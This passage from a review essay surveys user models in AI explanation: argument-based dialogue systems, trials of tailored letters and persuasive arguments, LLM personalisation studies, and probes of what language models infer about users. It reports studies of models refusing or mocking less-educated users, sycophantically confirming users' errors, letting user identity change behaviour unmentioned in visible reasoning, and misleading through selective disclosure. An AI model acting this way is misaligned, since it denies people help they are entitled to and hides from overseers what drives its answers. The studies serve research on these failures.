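| 20,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.10% | 0.75% |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 556 | 67.60% | 37.76% |

The dialogue produced the larger rise in 62 of the 64 combinations. The two exceptions, in the second and fourth rows, had short dialogues. Longer dialogues generally led to more updates and larger rises, as one would expect when the simulated user adopts what she is told. The results therefore measure how much information the dialogue transferred, but not how much of it a person would follow.

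### A test with people

Vasileiou and colleagues also tested DR-Arg on 97 people recruited online. Participants read about a new cleaning robot, Roomie, that would not connect to the internet, and then asked it why. Forty-nine received a single-shot explanation, based on the assumption that they knew what the introduction had told them. The other 48 could choose follow-up questions from a set of four and stop when they liked. Everyone then took a four-question quiz, with four possible answers per question, and rated their satisfaction.

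| | People | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference between 0.30 and 2.60 is very large, but 0.30 is suspiciously low, because guessing every answer would give an average score of 1.0. The single-shot group gave about 15 correct answers out of 196, when guessing would have produced about 49. Chance can't plausibly explain so few, so something must have steered people towards wrong answers.

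The introduction probably did, because it mentioned a flashing light beside the internet port "suggesting that it is in use". One quiz question was why the light was flashing. The right answer was that the battery was low, and "Internet port was in use" was among the wrong ones. The other correct answers were that Roomie had a hardware lock, that its licence had expired and that the app was out of date. Anyone who had read these facts in an explanation should have found the quiz easy, so the single-shot group's score suggests that its explanation left most of them out.

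The dialogue group could ask about more of the faults, and the quiz tested knowledge of those faults. Vasileiou and colleagues expect dialogue to help people because arguing engages them more actively, but this experiment cannot separate that benefit from the effect of extra information. A fairer comparison would give the other group a short text naming all four faults, or a transcript of another person's dialogue. If people who asked their own questions still did better, the interaction itself would explain the difference.

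The results within the dialogue group are harder to interpret because participants chose how many questions to ask. Those who asked more may have been more interested, or keener to earn the bonus of up to $2 for correct answers. The score of 1.18 is close to what guessing would produce, although Vasileiou and colleagues take it as a sign that even one question helps.

The satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret. One of the three statements that participants rated was "I would have liked to ask more questions to improve my understanding". Agreeing with it expresses dissatisfaction, but the paper does not mention reversing its ratings.

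### Leaving the questions to the user

A system that waits for questions depends on the user to ask them. Nearly a quarter of the dialogue group stopped after one question, although they knew little more than people who guessed. Gehlbach and colleagues found, using the arguments about merging schools, that people who have only part of the information tend to feel well informed.

The rules also limit what users can ask. In DR-Arg, a follow-up query must be about a premise the explainer has already stated. Suppose the bank has two separate reasons for its refusal, the applicant's low income and her two missed payments, and it gives the shorter argument, about income. If she accepts that argument, or asks only about its premises, the missed payments may never come up. She could then find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused because of the missed payments.

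DR-Arg also has no equivalent of "Huh?" The applicant has to pick out the statement she doubts, which the confused student in Moore's recording could not have done. Moore and Swartout later made this easier with an interface in which the user highlights part of an explanation and sees a menu of questions she could ask about it.

Such menus bring back some of the guesswork that the dialogue was supposed to avoid. Whoever writes the four questions for Roomie, or the rules that generate a menu, has to predict what people will not understand. The list of questions is therefore a predetermined user model, and it can omit the question a particular person needs.

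The dialogues can also be too long. The longest simulated ones ran to 556 moves, and no applicant will sit through that many. The system must therefore choose which points to discuss, and a user model is one way to do this. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that DR-Arg does not adapt its arguments to the user's beliefs and preferences, and cite the early version of Persona as a first step towards doing so.

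### Rules taken from real conversations

The rules of DR-Arg come from logic and earlier theories of dialogue. Madumal and colleagues instead derived rules from 398 recorded explanation dialogues, including journalistic interviews, question sessions on Reddit, US Supreme Court hearings and conversations with chatbots. They gave each piece of text a label, such as question, explanation, acknowledgement or argument, then worked out which labels tended to follow which.

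In the resulting protocol, one person asks and the other explains. After an explanation, either of them can start an argument about it, and the conversation can then return to explaining. This supports allowing both questions and objections, as DR-Arg does. In other respects, people behaved differently from the formal model. Most types of dialogue usually ended with an explanation, not a statement that the listener had understood, though listeners had often acknowledged earlier explanations.

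Walton had proposed that an explanation should end with an examination, in which the explainer tests whether the listener has understood. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their recordings, where listeners just indicated that they had understood. A system that copies ordinary conversation would therefore accept the user's claim to have understood, as DR-Arg does when the user says "understand". An applicant may say this out of politeness or because she wants to leave, so testing her understanding would be safer, even if people seldom test each other this way.

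The conversations with chatbots contained hardly any arguments. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) noted in an earlier version of the study, *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that people also almost never gave a chatbot the background to their questions, perhaps because they did not expect it to understand. These chatbots included Eliza, a very simple early program, and entrants in a 2016 competition, so people may well treat current systems differently. But if users do not expect a machine to listen to objections, giving them a move for objecting may not be enough.

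Madumal and colleagues then tested their protocol with 14 people playing a computer version of a board game about building railways. An assistant predicted the opponent's plans, partly from where the opponent was looking, and explained its predictions in a chat window. A hidden researcher wrote the assistant's messages. In one exchange, the assistant predicted a route to Houston, the player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the assistant agreed.

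The protocol fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. In the other five, players did two things at once, such as starting an argument before the assistant had answered their last question. But the hidden researcher followed the protocol, so half of every conversation was bound to fit it. The test also did not measure whether players understood the assistant's predictions any better.

### Saying what kind of help is needed

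When someone asks only "Why?", the explainer has to guess whether they doubt the decision or just want to understand it. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) removes some of this guesswork by giving participants three kinds of request. They ask for an explanation if they accept a statement but do not see why it is true, a justification if they do not accept it, and a clarification if they do not understand a term. With these requests, the bank's explainer would not need a user model to distinguish an applicant who disputes the income limit from one who has never heard of it.

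The game is for groups of experts, human or artificial, who need to agree on a recommendation. Its 14 requirements, drawn from medical publications about how specialists communicate, include equal participation and a way to resolve disagreements. Anyone who receives one of the three requests has to answer it before saying anything else.

The system has no move for saying "I disagree". A participant who objects has to ask for a justification or put forward a competing view. When the dialogue ends, the system treats everything that nobody has formally challenged as agreed, which can produce odd results. In one example, a doctor recommends a thyroid test. A colleague says it is unnecessary, and the doctor replies "Okay". The test stays on the list of agreed recommendations because the colleague gave a reason against it without formally questioning it. If the colleague first asks for an explanation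 of the test, the system removes the test from the list.

The designers warn that an unassertive participant could end up committed to something she does not believe. The risk would be greater for a loan applicant facing a bank than for a doctor among colleagues. If the bank treated the applicant's silence as agreement, it would be assuming something about her beliefs after all.

Six final-year medical students tried the game in two groups of three, choosing the type of each message from a menu and typing the content. Half found the request for a justification aggressive and said they would never use it in practice. Half also wanted a way to express partial agreement, such as "I agree, but". One student liked having no option to disagree, because asking for an explanation seemed less likely to end in deadlock. The students had no conflicts, so the trial did not test how well the game resolves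 them.

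## Whether tailoring helps people

Designers build user models because they expect a message fitted to the listener to work better than a standard one. A fair test would give some people the fitted message and others a good standard one, and keep everything else the same. Hadoux and Hunter compared their cycling chatbot only with randomly chosen arguments, but other researchers have run stricter comparisons. Most of these comparisons measured whether people changed their opinions or habits. Few measured whether people understood something better, which is what an explainer needs to know.

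### Letters to smokers

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports one of the largest of these tests. The researchers recruited 2,553 smokers through six general practices in Aberdeen. Everyone filled in a four-page questionnaire about how much they smoked, what they liked and disliked about it, and whether they meant to stop. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received a letter that a computer system called STOP had composed from their answers, another a standard letter, and the third only a note of thanks.

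STOP sorted smokers into seven categories by their intention to quit and the balance between what they liked and disliked about smoking. The category determined the main topics of the letter, and individual answers determined the details. One woman said that smoking helped her cope with stress and that she feared gaining weight. Her letter addressed both points and reminded her that she had once stopped for more than a month. To produce the standard letter, the researchers ran STOP on a blank questionnaire and tidied up the result. Because both letters drew on the same expertise and text, comparing them was an unusually clean test of tailoring.

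Six months later the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with saliva tests.

| | Tailored letter | Standard letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 857 | 846 | 850 |
| Confirmed as having quit | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Said they remembered a letter | 64% | 46% | 21% |
| Had kept the letter | 29% | 19% | n/a |

People were more likely to remember and keep the tailored letter, but it did not help more of them quit smoking. The tailored group happened to include more heavy smokers, who rarely manage to quit, but even among light smokers, slightly fewer people quit with the tailored letter (4.3%) than with the standard one (4.9%).

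The trial does not rule out a small benefit from tailoring. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 percentage points in favour of the standard letter to 1.0 point in favour of the tailored one. A one-point gain would be worth having, since the standard letter gained only 1.8 points over no letter.

In *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, Reiter, Robertson and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why STOP failed. Getting a letter from the doctor may matter more than what the letter says. Tailoring may also need more information than a multiple-choice form can collect. For example, a single mother told the researchers that she had given up an earlier attempt to quit smoking because of the stress of a child's tantrum, which the form had no way to record. Finally, the letters may have helped some people in certain groups, such as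 heavy smokers, but too few for the trial to detect the effect.

Their remaining suggestion is that STOP tailored the letters badly, and there is some evidence for this. The most common complaint about the content was that it gave too little practical advice on how to stop. Only about a third of STOP's tailored letters included such advice, because the system was based on a theory that people who are not ready to quit need motivation first. The standard letter always included it. If the advice was useful to most smokers, leaving it out on the basis of the user model made the tailored letters worse. The bank makes the same mistake when it assumes that an applicant already knows about the income limit.

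Other trials of tailored health advice have had mixed results. Lennox and colleagues counted eight sound trials, five of which found a benefit. All five relied on people's own reports of quitting. In Aberdeen, 154 people said they had quit, but the researchers could confirm only 89. A later trial, reported by the doctors' magazine Pulse, found that 17% of smokers attended a stop-smoking service after receiving a letter about their personal risk, compared with 9% after a general invitation. But the programme also offered an introductory session, so the letter may not account for the whole difference.

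### Arguments about houses

A smaller experiment on choosing a house came out in favour of tailoring. Carenini and Moore (2001), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring*, built a system that first asks people how much they care about each feature of a house. It then estimates the value of a house to a particular user as

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where each v is the user's score for one feature, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight she gives that feature. The weights add up to 1. For one user, the score for distance from a park falls steadily from 1 at the park to 0 at 3.2 miles, so a house one mile away scores 0.69.

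The system uses these numbers to decide which features to mention, in what order and with which adjectives. For a user who cared most about location, it began its argument for one house with the safe neighbourhood and described the quality of the house as "good". For a user who cared most about quality, it began with the view and the Victorian style and described the quality as "excellent".

In the experiment, people chose their four favourite houses from a set. The system then invented a new house for each person that they ought to like. Ten people read an argument for their house tailored to their preferences, ten read an argument written for someone who cares equally about every feature, and ten read no argument. Everyone could see all the facts about their house on a chart.

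People then rated the new house and the four favourites they had chosen. On average, the new house scored 0.88 standard deviations above the favourites with the tailored argument, 0.33 with the untailored one and 0.25 with no argument. The difference between the two arguments was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Carenini and Moore found no significant difference on their other measures of effectiveness, including whether people added the house to their list. Their fuller account, *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (2006), describes the benefit of tailoring as "only marginally confirmed" but adds that tests by other researchers supported it.

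The length of the argument had a larger effect. A fourth group of ten read a longer version of the tailored argument, and their average score was only 0.05. This suggests that an argument tailored to its reader can still do poorly if it is too long.

A higher score for a house helps the estate agent but not necessarily the buyer. Carenini points out in *Evaluating User-Tailored Evaluative Arguments* that an adviser should raise someone's opinion of a house only as far as her own preferences justify. The preference model estimates that level. People who read the short tailored argument liked the house 0.24 more than the model predicted, while those who read the untailored one liked it 0.22 less. Neither gap was statistically significant with so few people, but on these figures, tailoring made the argument more persuasive without bringing people's opinions closer to their preferences.

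### Language models that know something about the user

A language model can tailor a message to anyone at almost no cost, so recent experiments have been far larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults who talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

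The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. The other two also used details such as age, gender and party, either to train the model or to select its most promising replies. Averaged over all three, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than 1 point.

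Other changes had much larger effects. Conversations with models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much as personalisation. Telling them to use moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, worked less well than the basic instruction. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an explainer cannot simply copy them.

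*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from Salvi and colleagues (2025), that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That increase would turn a 30% chance of persuading someone into a 44% chance. But according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the study compared human debaters with GPT-4 equipped with demographic information. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison, it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4.

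*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes another way to overestimate the effect of tailoring. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in which every chatbot personalised its answers. When they analysed the conversations afterwards, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. They ran a fourth experiment with a group who received no personalised answers, and found no significant difference.

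*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals aimed at the recipient's demographic group, at a different group, and at nobody in particular. In both of its studies, the wrongly targeted appeals did worse than the general ones. The correctly targeted appeals raised more money than the general ones in only one study, where the human writers were addressing their own group. The paper also lists a 2024 study of microtargeting by Hackenburg and Margetts among those that found no effect. Since wrong targeting reduced donations more consistently than correct targeting increased them, a system should be fairly sure of its user model before acting on it.

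Yazan and colleagues tested a milder kind of tailoring, which changes only how the arguments are illustrated. They told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting aside money for its risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. For half the participants, it explained its arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. The researchers also made its tone either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

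In a neutral tone, the tailored explanations were less persuasive than the plain ones, lowering people's confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale. In a warm tone this disadvantage disappeared, but the warm, tailored assistant was still no more persuasive than the neutral, plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, since they added about 21 words to each answer but no information about flood barriers. The reason is uncertain because the analogies also made the answers easier to read, and the analysis could not separate these effects.

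### Why the results differ

| Study | What the system knew | What tailoring changed | What it had to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennox and colleagues | Habits, reasons and intentions | Topics and wording | A standard letter with practical advice | No more people quit |
| Carenini and Moore | Weight given to each feature of a house | Choice, order and description of features | An argument that weighted all features equally | People liked the house more |
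| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics | The model's side of a conversation | The same conversation without this information | 0.43 points more persuasive |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Demographic group | The appeal | A general appeal | More donations in one study of two |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or studies, and hobbies | Analogies and terms | The same arguments in plain terms | Less persuasive in a neutral tone |

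Whether tailoring helps depends partly on what the system knows about the person. If the bank knows that an applicant is a nurse, it can compare her repayments to doses of medicine, but it still won't know which of its reasons she needs to hear. It would know that if it knew she believed it had forgotten her rent. Carenini and Moore's system had this more useful kind of information, because the weights showed which facts mattered to each user. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study in which fitting explanations to people's own decision criteria made them agree with an AI system's advice more often in two of three tasks. The analogies that Yazan and colleagues tested themselves had no detectable effect on decisions.

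But good information is not enough. STOP had information about each smoker's reasons for smoking, and Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's opinions in their own words, yet tailoring achieved little in either case. In both experiments the untailored message was already strong. STOP's standard letter contained advice that almost any smoker could use. The language models without personal information could still respond to what the participant typed, so even the "untailored" conversations adapted to the person. That experiment therefore measured the value of having personal information in advance, and much of that information may come out in a conversation anyway.

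Carenini and Moore's system was compared with a weaker baseline, an argument that weighted all features of a house equally. Such an argument suits almost nobody, because few people care as much about the size of the porch as about crime in the neighbourhood. An argument based on the average buyer's preferences would have been harder to beat. Similarly, a bank's standard explanation that covers the most common misunderstandings might serve most applicants nearly as well as an individual one. Tailoring can help most when listeners differ so much that no single message suits them.

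The number of participants matters too. With ten people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in wording. Small experiments therefore miss most real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough people to measure an effect of less than half a point. STOP's trial was large, but its comparison of the two letters depended on only 67 people who quit.

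An average can also hide large benefits to some people. In a later analysis, Lennox and colleagues found that, among heavy smokers who did not quit, those who received the tailored letter were 76% more likely to move closer to trying to quit than those who received no letter. They say that this finding needs confirmation. An applicant with an unusual objection may similarly gain much more from a tailored explanation than the other people in a trial, but would barely affect the trial's average.

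### Feeling informed and being informed

All these experiments concern persuasion or behaviour. Whether a message changes someone's mind does not show whether it helped her understand. Trials of explanations therefore need their own measures, and the choice of measures matters a great deal.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, studied explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They did not tailor the explanations to individuals, but they tested the effects of content and format, both of which a designer might want to tailor.

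The researchers took the content of the explanations from two methods that measure how much each fact about a patient contributes to the estimated risk. Occlusion-1 replaces one fact with a healthy person's value and measures how much the estimated risk changes. SHAP averages the effect of such changes over many combinations of the other facts, which is harder to describe. They showed the SHAP results as charts, and the Occlusion-1 results either as charts or as sentences such as "loss of appetite increased this risk by 11.287%".

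Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood the explanations and how much they trusted them. They then had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions.

| | Members of the public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Felt understanding, Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
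| Felt understanding, Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |
| Better at picking the meaning of Occlusion-1 than of SHAP? | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Medical students and members of the public both felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart, and members of the public also trusted it more. But neither group was significantly better at identifying what the Occlusion-1 percentages meant. Members of the public scored at about chance level with both methods, and medical students clearly beat chance only with Occlusion-1.

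One example shows why the percentages are hard to interpret. QCancer gives a 65-year-old smoker with several symptoms a risk of 31.9%. According to the text, her difficulty swallowing increased this by 30.8%, her age by 28.7% and her indigestion by 22.1%. The figures for all six facts add up to about 108%, more than three times the risk they are meant to explain. The method is working correctly, because several facts together produce the high risk and removing any one of them would lower it sharply. But a reader who takes each figure as a share of the total risk, one of the wrong answers in the test, has misunderstood the explanation, even if it seemed clear.

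When the researchers asked which fact had mattered most, 72% of the public and 86% of the students answered correctly for at least three patients out of four. Someone can learn from an explanation which fact was most important without learning what its number means. A trial that asked about only one of these would have given a misleading picture of what people understood.

The results give some support to choosing a format for each audience. Members of the public felt they understood Occlusion-1 better as text than as a chart, while the medical students rated the two about equally. Rago and colleagues suggest fitting explanations to people's expertise and their skill with graphs and numbers. However, the test of meaning combined the two formats, so it does not show whether text improved people's actual understanding.

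*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) leaves a similar gap. It added explanations written by a language model to charts from seven kinds of explainable AI. On a five-point scale, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. The gains were larger among people with less experience of such charts, which is a reason to offer beginners more text. But the analysis indicates that trust rose because people felt they understood more. If they were mistaken about that, a clearer-sounding explanation can lead people to trust it more than they should.

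The opposite can happen as well. In Robrecht and colleagues' trial with the board game, the fully adaptive explanations led to better test results than the fixed ones, but people rated their structure and relevance lower. A designer who had relied on those ratings would have kept the fixed explanation. This trial is also closer than the others to a test of whether a learned user model improves understanding, although it found no significant benefit over a partly preset one. (In the trial of DR-Arg, the dialogue gave people extra information, so it cannot settle the question either.)

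Trust and decisions also don't always change together. *Sensed but Not Told* reviews studies in which chatbots that used emotional language or displayed a personality changed people's trust and empathy, but didn't consistently change how much people gave to charity. In the flood barrier experiment, tailoring made no detectable difference to trust. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had. Yazan and colleagues deliberately made neither side correct, so the experiment can't show whether these people decided better or worse.

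The most important question about an explainer that tailors its explanations is whether the tailoring helps people. Vasileiou and colleagues propose checking whether people who argue with an AI system make fewer errors than people or systems working alone. A bank could run such a test with past refusals, some sound and some based on a mistake, such as another customer's letter in the file. Some applicants would read tailored explanations and others a good standard one, and all would then decide whether to appeal. If tailoring only made the explanations more persuasive, fewer people would appeal, whether the refusal was sound or mistaken. If it helped them understand, they would appeal fewer of the sound refusals and more of the mistaken ones.

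## What language models assume about their users

Most of the user models described so far exist because a designer decided what to record about people, but a language model forms one without such a decision. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a language model's user model as the set of inferences it makes about the user during their interaction. If a bank uses a language model to explain its refusals, those inferences can affect the explanation an applicant gets, even if the bank never meant to tailor it.

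### Where the inferences come from

Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and clues about the writer improve the prediction. A letter that begins with a complaint about a pension will probably continue differently from one that begins with exam results. Models apply the same skill to the people who write to them. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, could accurately infer people's demographic information from their essays alone.

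A chatbot often has information about its user beyond the wording of her request. She may mention her job, or the chatbot may have stored notes from earlier conversations. The company that runs it can also add information that she never typed. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model the email address of the user's account. If the address is at a law firm, the model has learned something about the user before she asks anything.

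A language model's user model can include things that Persona's fixed set of statements would leave out, because nobody has to list the possible listeners in advance. But it is less stable. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a language model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping to that account or revising it properly when new evidence arrives. An applicant could explain that her guarantor has not withdrawn, get a sensible reply, and find two answers later that the system has gone back to its first assumption.

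### Reading the user model from inside

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something about the user from the numbers that make up a language model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not be using it. To test whether it is, researchers change the numbers and see whether the model's answers change.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did both with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. On conversations held out from training, their best probes identified these attributes 94% to 98% of the time.

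The researchers then shifted the model's internal state towards one group or another. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it falsely replied that there were no direct flights. Suggesting a cheaper option might have been reasonable tailoring.

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed the four estimates beside the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All 19 people had degrees, and 17 were between 18 and 34. Guessing "adult woman with a college education" for everyone would have been right more often, at least 82% of the time. The estimates were also less accurate for women (58.6% over all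 turns) than for men (70.4%).

Later work gives another reason for caution about probes trained on artificial conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on prompts that began with an obvious clue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at recovering what the model had inferred in real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that task.

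Holmov and colleagues tested what a model had inferred about its user by asking it multiple-choice questions after each conversation about 13 attributes, including income, emotional state and trust in AI. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers, gave these to a copy of the model without the conversation, and adjusted the compression until the copy's answers nearly matched the original's.

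Editing the compressed version changes the model's estimates much more reliably than editing the full internal state. In Llama-3.1-8B, edits to the compressed version switched the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for edits to the full state. Changing the model's estimate of the user's intentions also changed how often it refused requests. However, edits aimed at one attribute changed the answers about the others 37% of the time on average. Someone who corrected her gender on a dashboard built this way might also change the model's estimate of her income without knowing it.

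Holmov and colleagues averaged over many conversations to find the "default user" of three language models. All three had a similar default, a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, neutral emotions and harmless intentions, though the models were highly confident only about his intentions. No designer chose this default, and it depends partly on the conversations in the sample. Still, someone who reveals little about herself may get answers meant for this man.

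The model's inferences in these results may be wrong. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, compared a model's inferences with what people had said about themselves. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large 2026 model, 7,481 real conversations and asked it to identify seven characteristics of each user. It did better on gender and English proficiency than it would have by always naming the largest group, but not on the other five. For education it scored 33%, while always naming the largest group would have scored 60%.

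### When the answers get worse

A wrong guess about a user's education does harm only if it changes the model's answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether describing the user changes the answers. They gave three models 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, with and without a short biography of the user. All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not significant.

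| Model (2024 versions) | Refused to answer, no biography | Refused to answer, less educated foreign user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Claude Opus was the only model that refused these users more often than others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read its refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones. In one case, the model declined because the question seemed too technical for someone from a small village. It often answered the same questions correctly for other users. A bank's system that behaved like this would withhold an explanation an applicant needed because it predicted that she could not follow it.

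All three models are now out of date, and the biographies were crude. Language models wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies tend towards caricature. Neplenbroek and colleagues used more recent models, including Qwen3.6, and replaced the biographies with real conversations. They added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to each conversation.

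The differences between demographic groups were small. Where they were significant, the recommended salaries for the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. In the other areas, at most two answers in 50 differed. But recommended salaries could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

The topic of the earlier conversation explained more of this variation than the user's demographic group did. Users got higher salary recommendations after discussing luxury travel and lower ones after discussing a job search. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. A model can therefore treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to which. An applicant who asked the bank's assistant about cheap holidays last week might get different advice about her loan today, and knowing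 her age, gender and education would not explain the difference.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues studied conversations in which people rarely stated their background, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues told the models about it directly. A bank's system may be closer to the second case, because the application form gives the applicant's job and perhaps her education. Stored memories can also state such facts. The two studies also measured different things, since a salary recommendation, unlike an exam question, has no single right answer.

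Zhong and colleagues tested whether current models respond differently depending on who the user is. They gave Claude models the names, jobs and email addresses of 280 people, a quarter of them well known in AI, and set tasks that had nothing to do with who was asking. In one task, the model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and rated its confidence that it would act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower for the well-known AI figures than for ordinary people, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. In a follow-up with 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence when the user was Askell than when the user was an ordinary person.

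The effects are mostly small, and the tasks did not involve explaining a decision. The more important finding for explanation is that the models often did not mention the user in their visible reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception. A bank that checked its explainer by reading this reasoning could easily miss the influence of the applicant's identity.

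Answers can also get worse when the user model is accurate, because a sycophantic language model agrees with the user's mistakes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training contributes to this, because people who rate answers may prefer those that confirm their beliefs. Suppose an applicant writes, "I expect you refused me because I'm self-employed." A sycophantic explainer would confirm this, although the real reason was that her income was too low for the repayments. More information about her opinions, such as stored memories, would give it more opportunities to agree with her. Novices are especially at risk because they are less able to spot the error. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2026), Bo and colleagues studied sycophantic language models that mislead novices solving problems.

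### Building a user model on purpose

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should use this ability to help people understand the models. Interpretability researchers usually inspect a model from outside, for example with probes. In agentic interpretability, the model takes an active part by talking with a person over several turns. It infers what she knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help her understand the model better. It may also offer explanations she has not asked for.

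One imagined example is a chess program that has discovered strategies no human knows. It infers from conversation with a player that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, so it sets her puzzles that lead to one of these strategies in small steps. Without a user model, it would have to guess what she needed or explain everything at length.

Kim and colleagues propose testing such a system by checking whether people can predict what it will do in new cases. After the explanation, a bank could show an applicant five invented applications and ask which ones it would refuse. Such tests would be expensive because each person would have a different conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development, but these can leave out a lot about real users, as the simulated users in earlier sections show.

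As with model reconciliation, the obvious worry is deception. Mirsky and colleagues add that an explainer can mislead people by choosing which true statements to disclose. For example, a bank might refuse a loan because of the applicant's low income and two missed payments. If the bank's system estimated that she would dispute the missed payments, it could mention only her income. She would have no false belief to correct, but she would not know that the missed payments also counted against her.

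Kim and colleagues reply that most advanced models had not yet shown consistent and severe deception, so people should use the time to learn from them. They recommend inspecting models from outside when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's internal state while questioning it and comparing its answers with what researchers observe. Even without altering the model, long questioning makes a false story harder to keep consistent.

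The third reply is promising against outright lies but weaker against selective disclosure. True statements do not contradict each other, so questioning may not expose an omission unless someone asks about the missing subject. An applicant also cannot inspect the model's internal state and would have to rely on someone else to do it.

A model can also mislead people without deception because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, models often lack accurate information about why they behave as they do. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a traveller who asks an assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether those preferences affected the recommendation or the assistant added them afterwards. The personal details make the explanation more convincing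 without making it more faithful. A developer could check by deleting the preferences from the conversation and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

### Systems that write the user model down

Some recent systems keep an explicit user model alongside the language model, so that people can see at least part of what the system assumes. PONTE, which Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, present, turns the output of standard explanation tools into text for a particular reader. Its user model consists of four numbers from 0 to 1:

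- technicality, from plain language to exact figures and specialist terms
- verbosity, from short statements to flowing prose
- depth, from separate facts to an account of how they interact
- actionability, from describing the decision to advising what to do next

The numbers start from a typical profile, such as that of a patient or a clinician. When the user comments on an explanation, a language model converts her comment into a change between −1 and 1 for each number. PONTE then calculates

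new value = old value + 0.2 × change,

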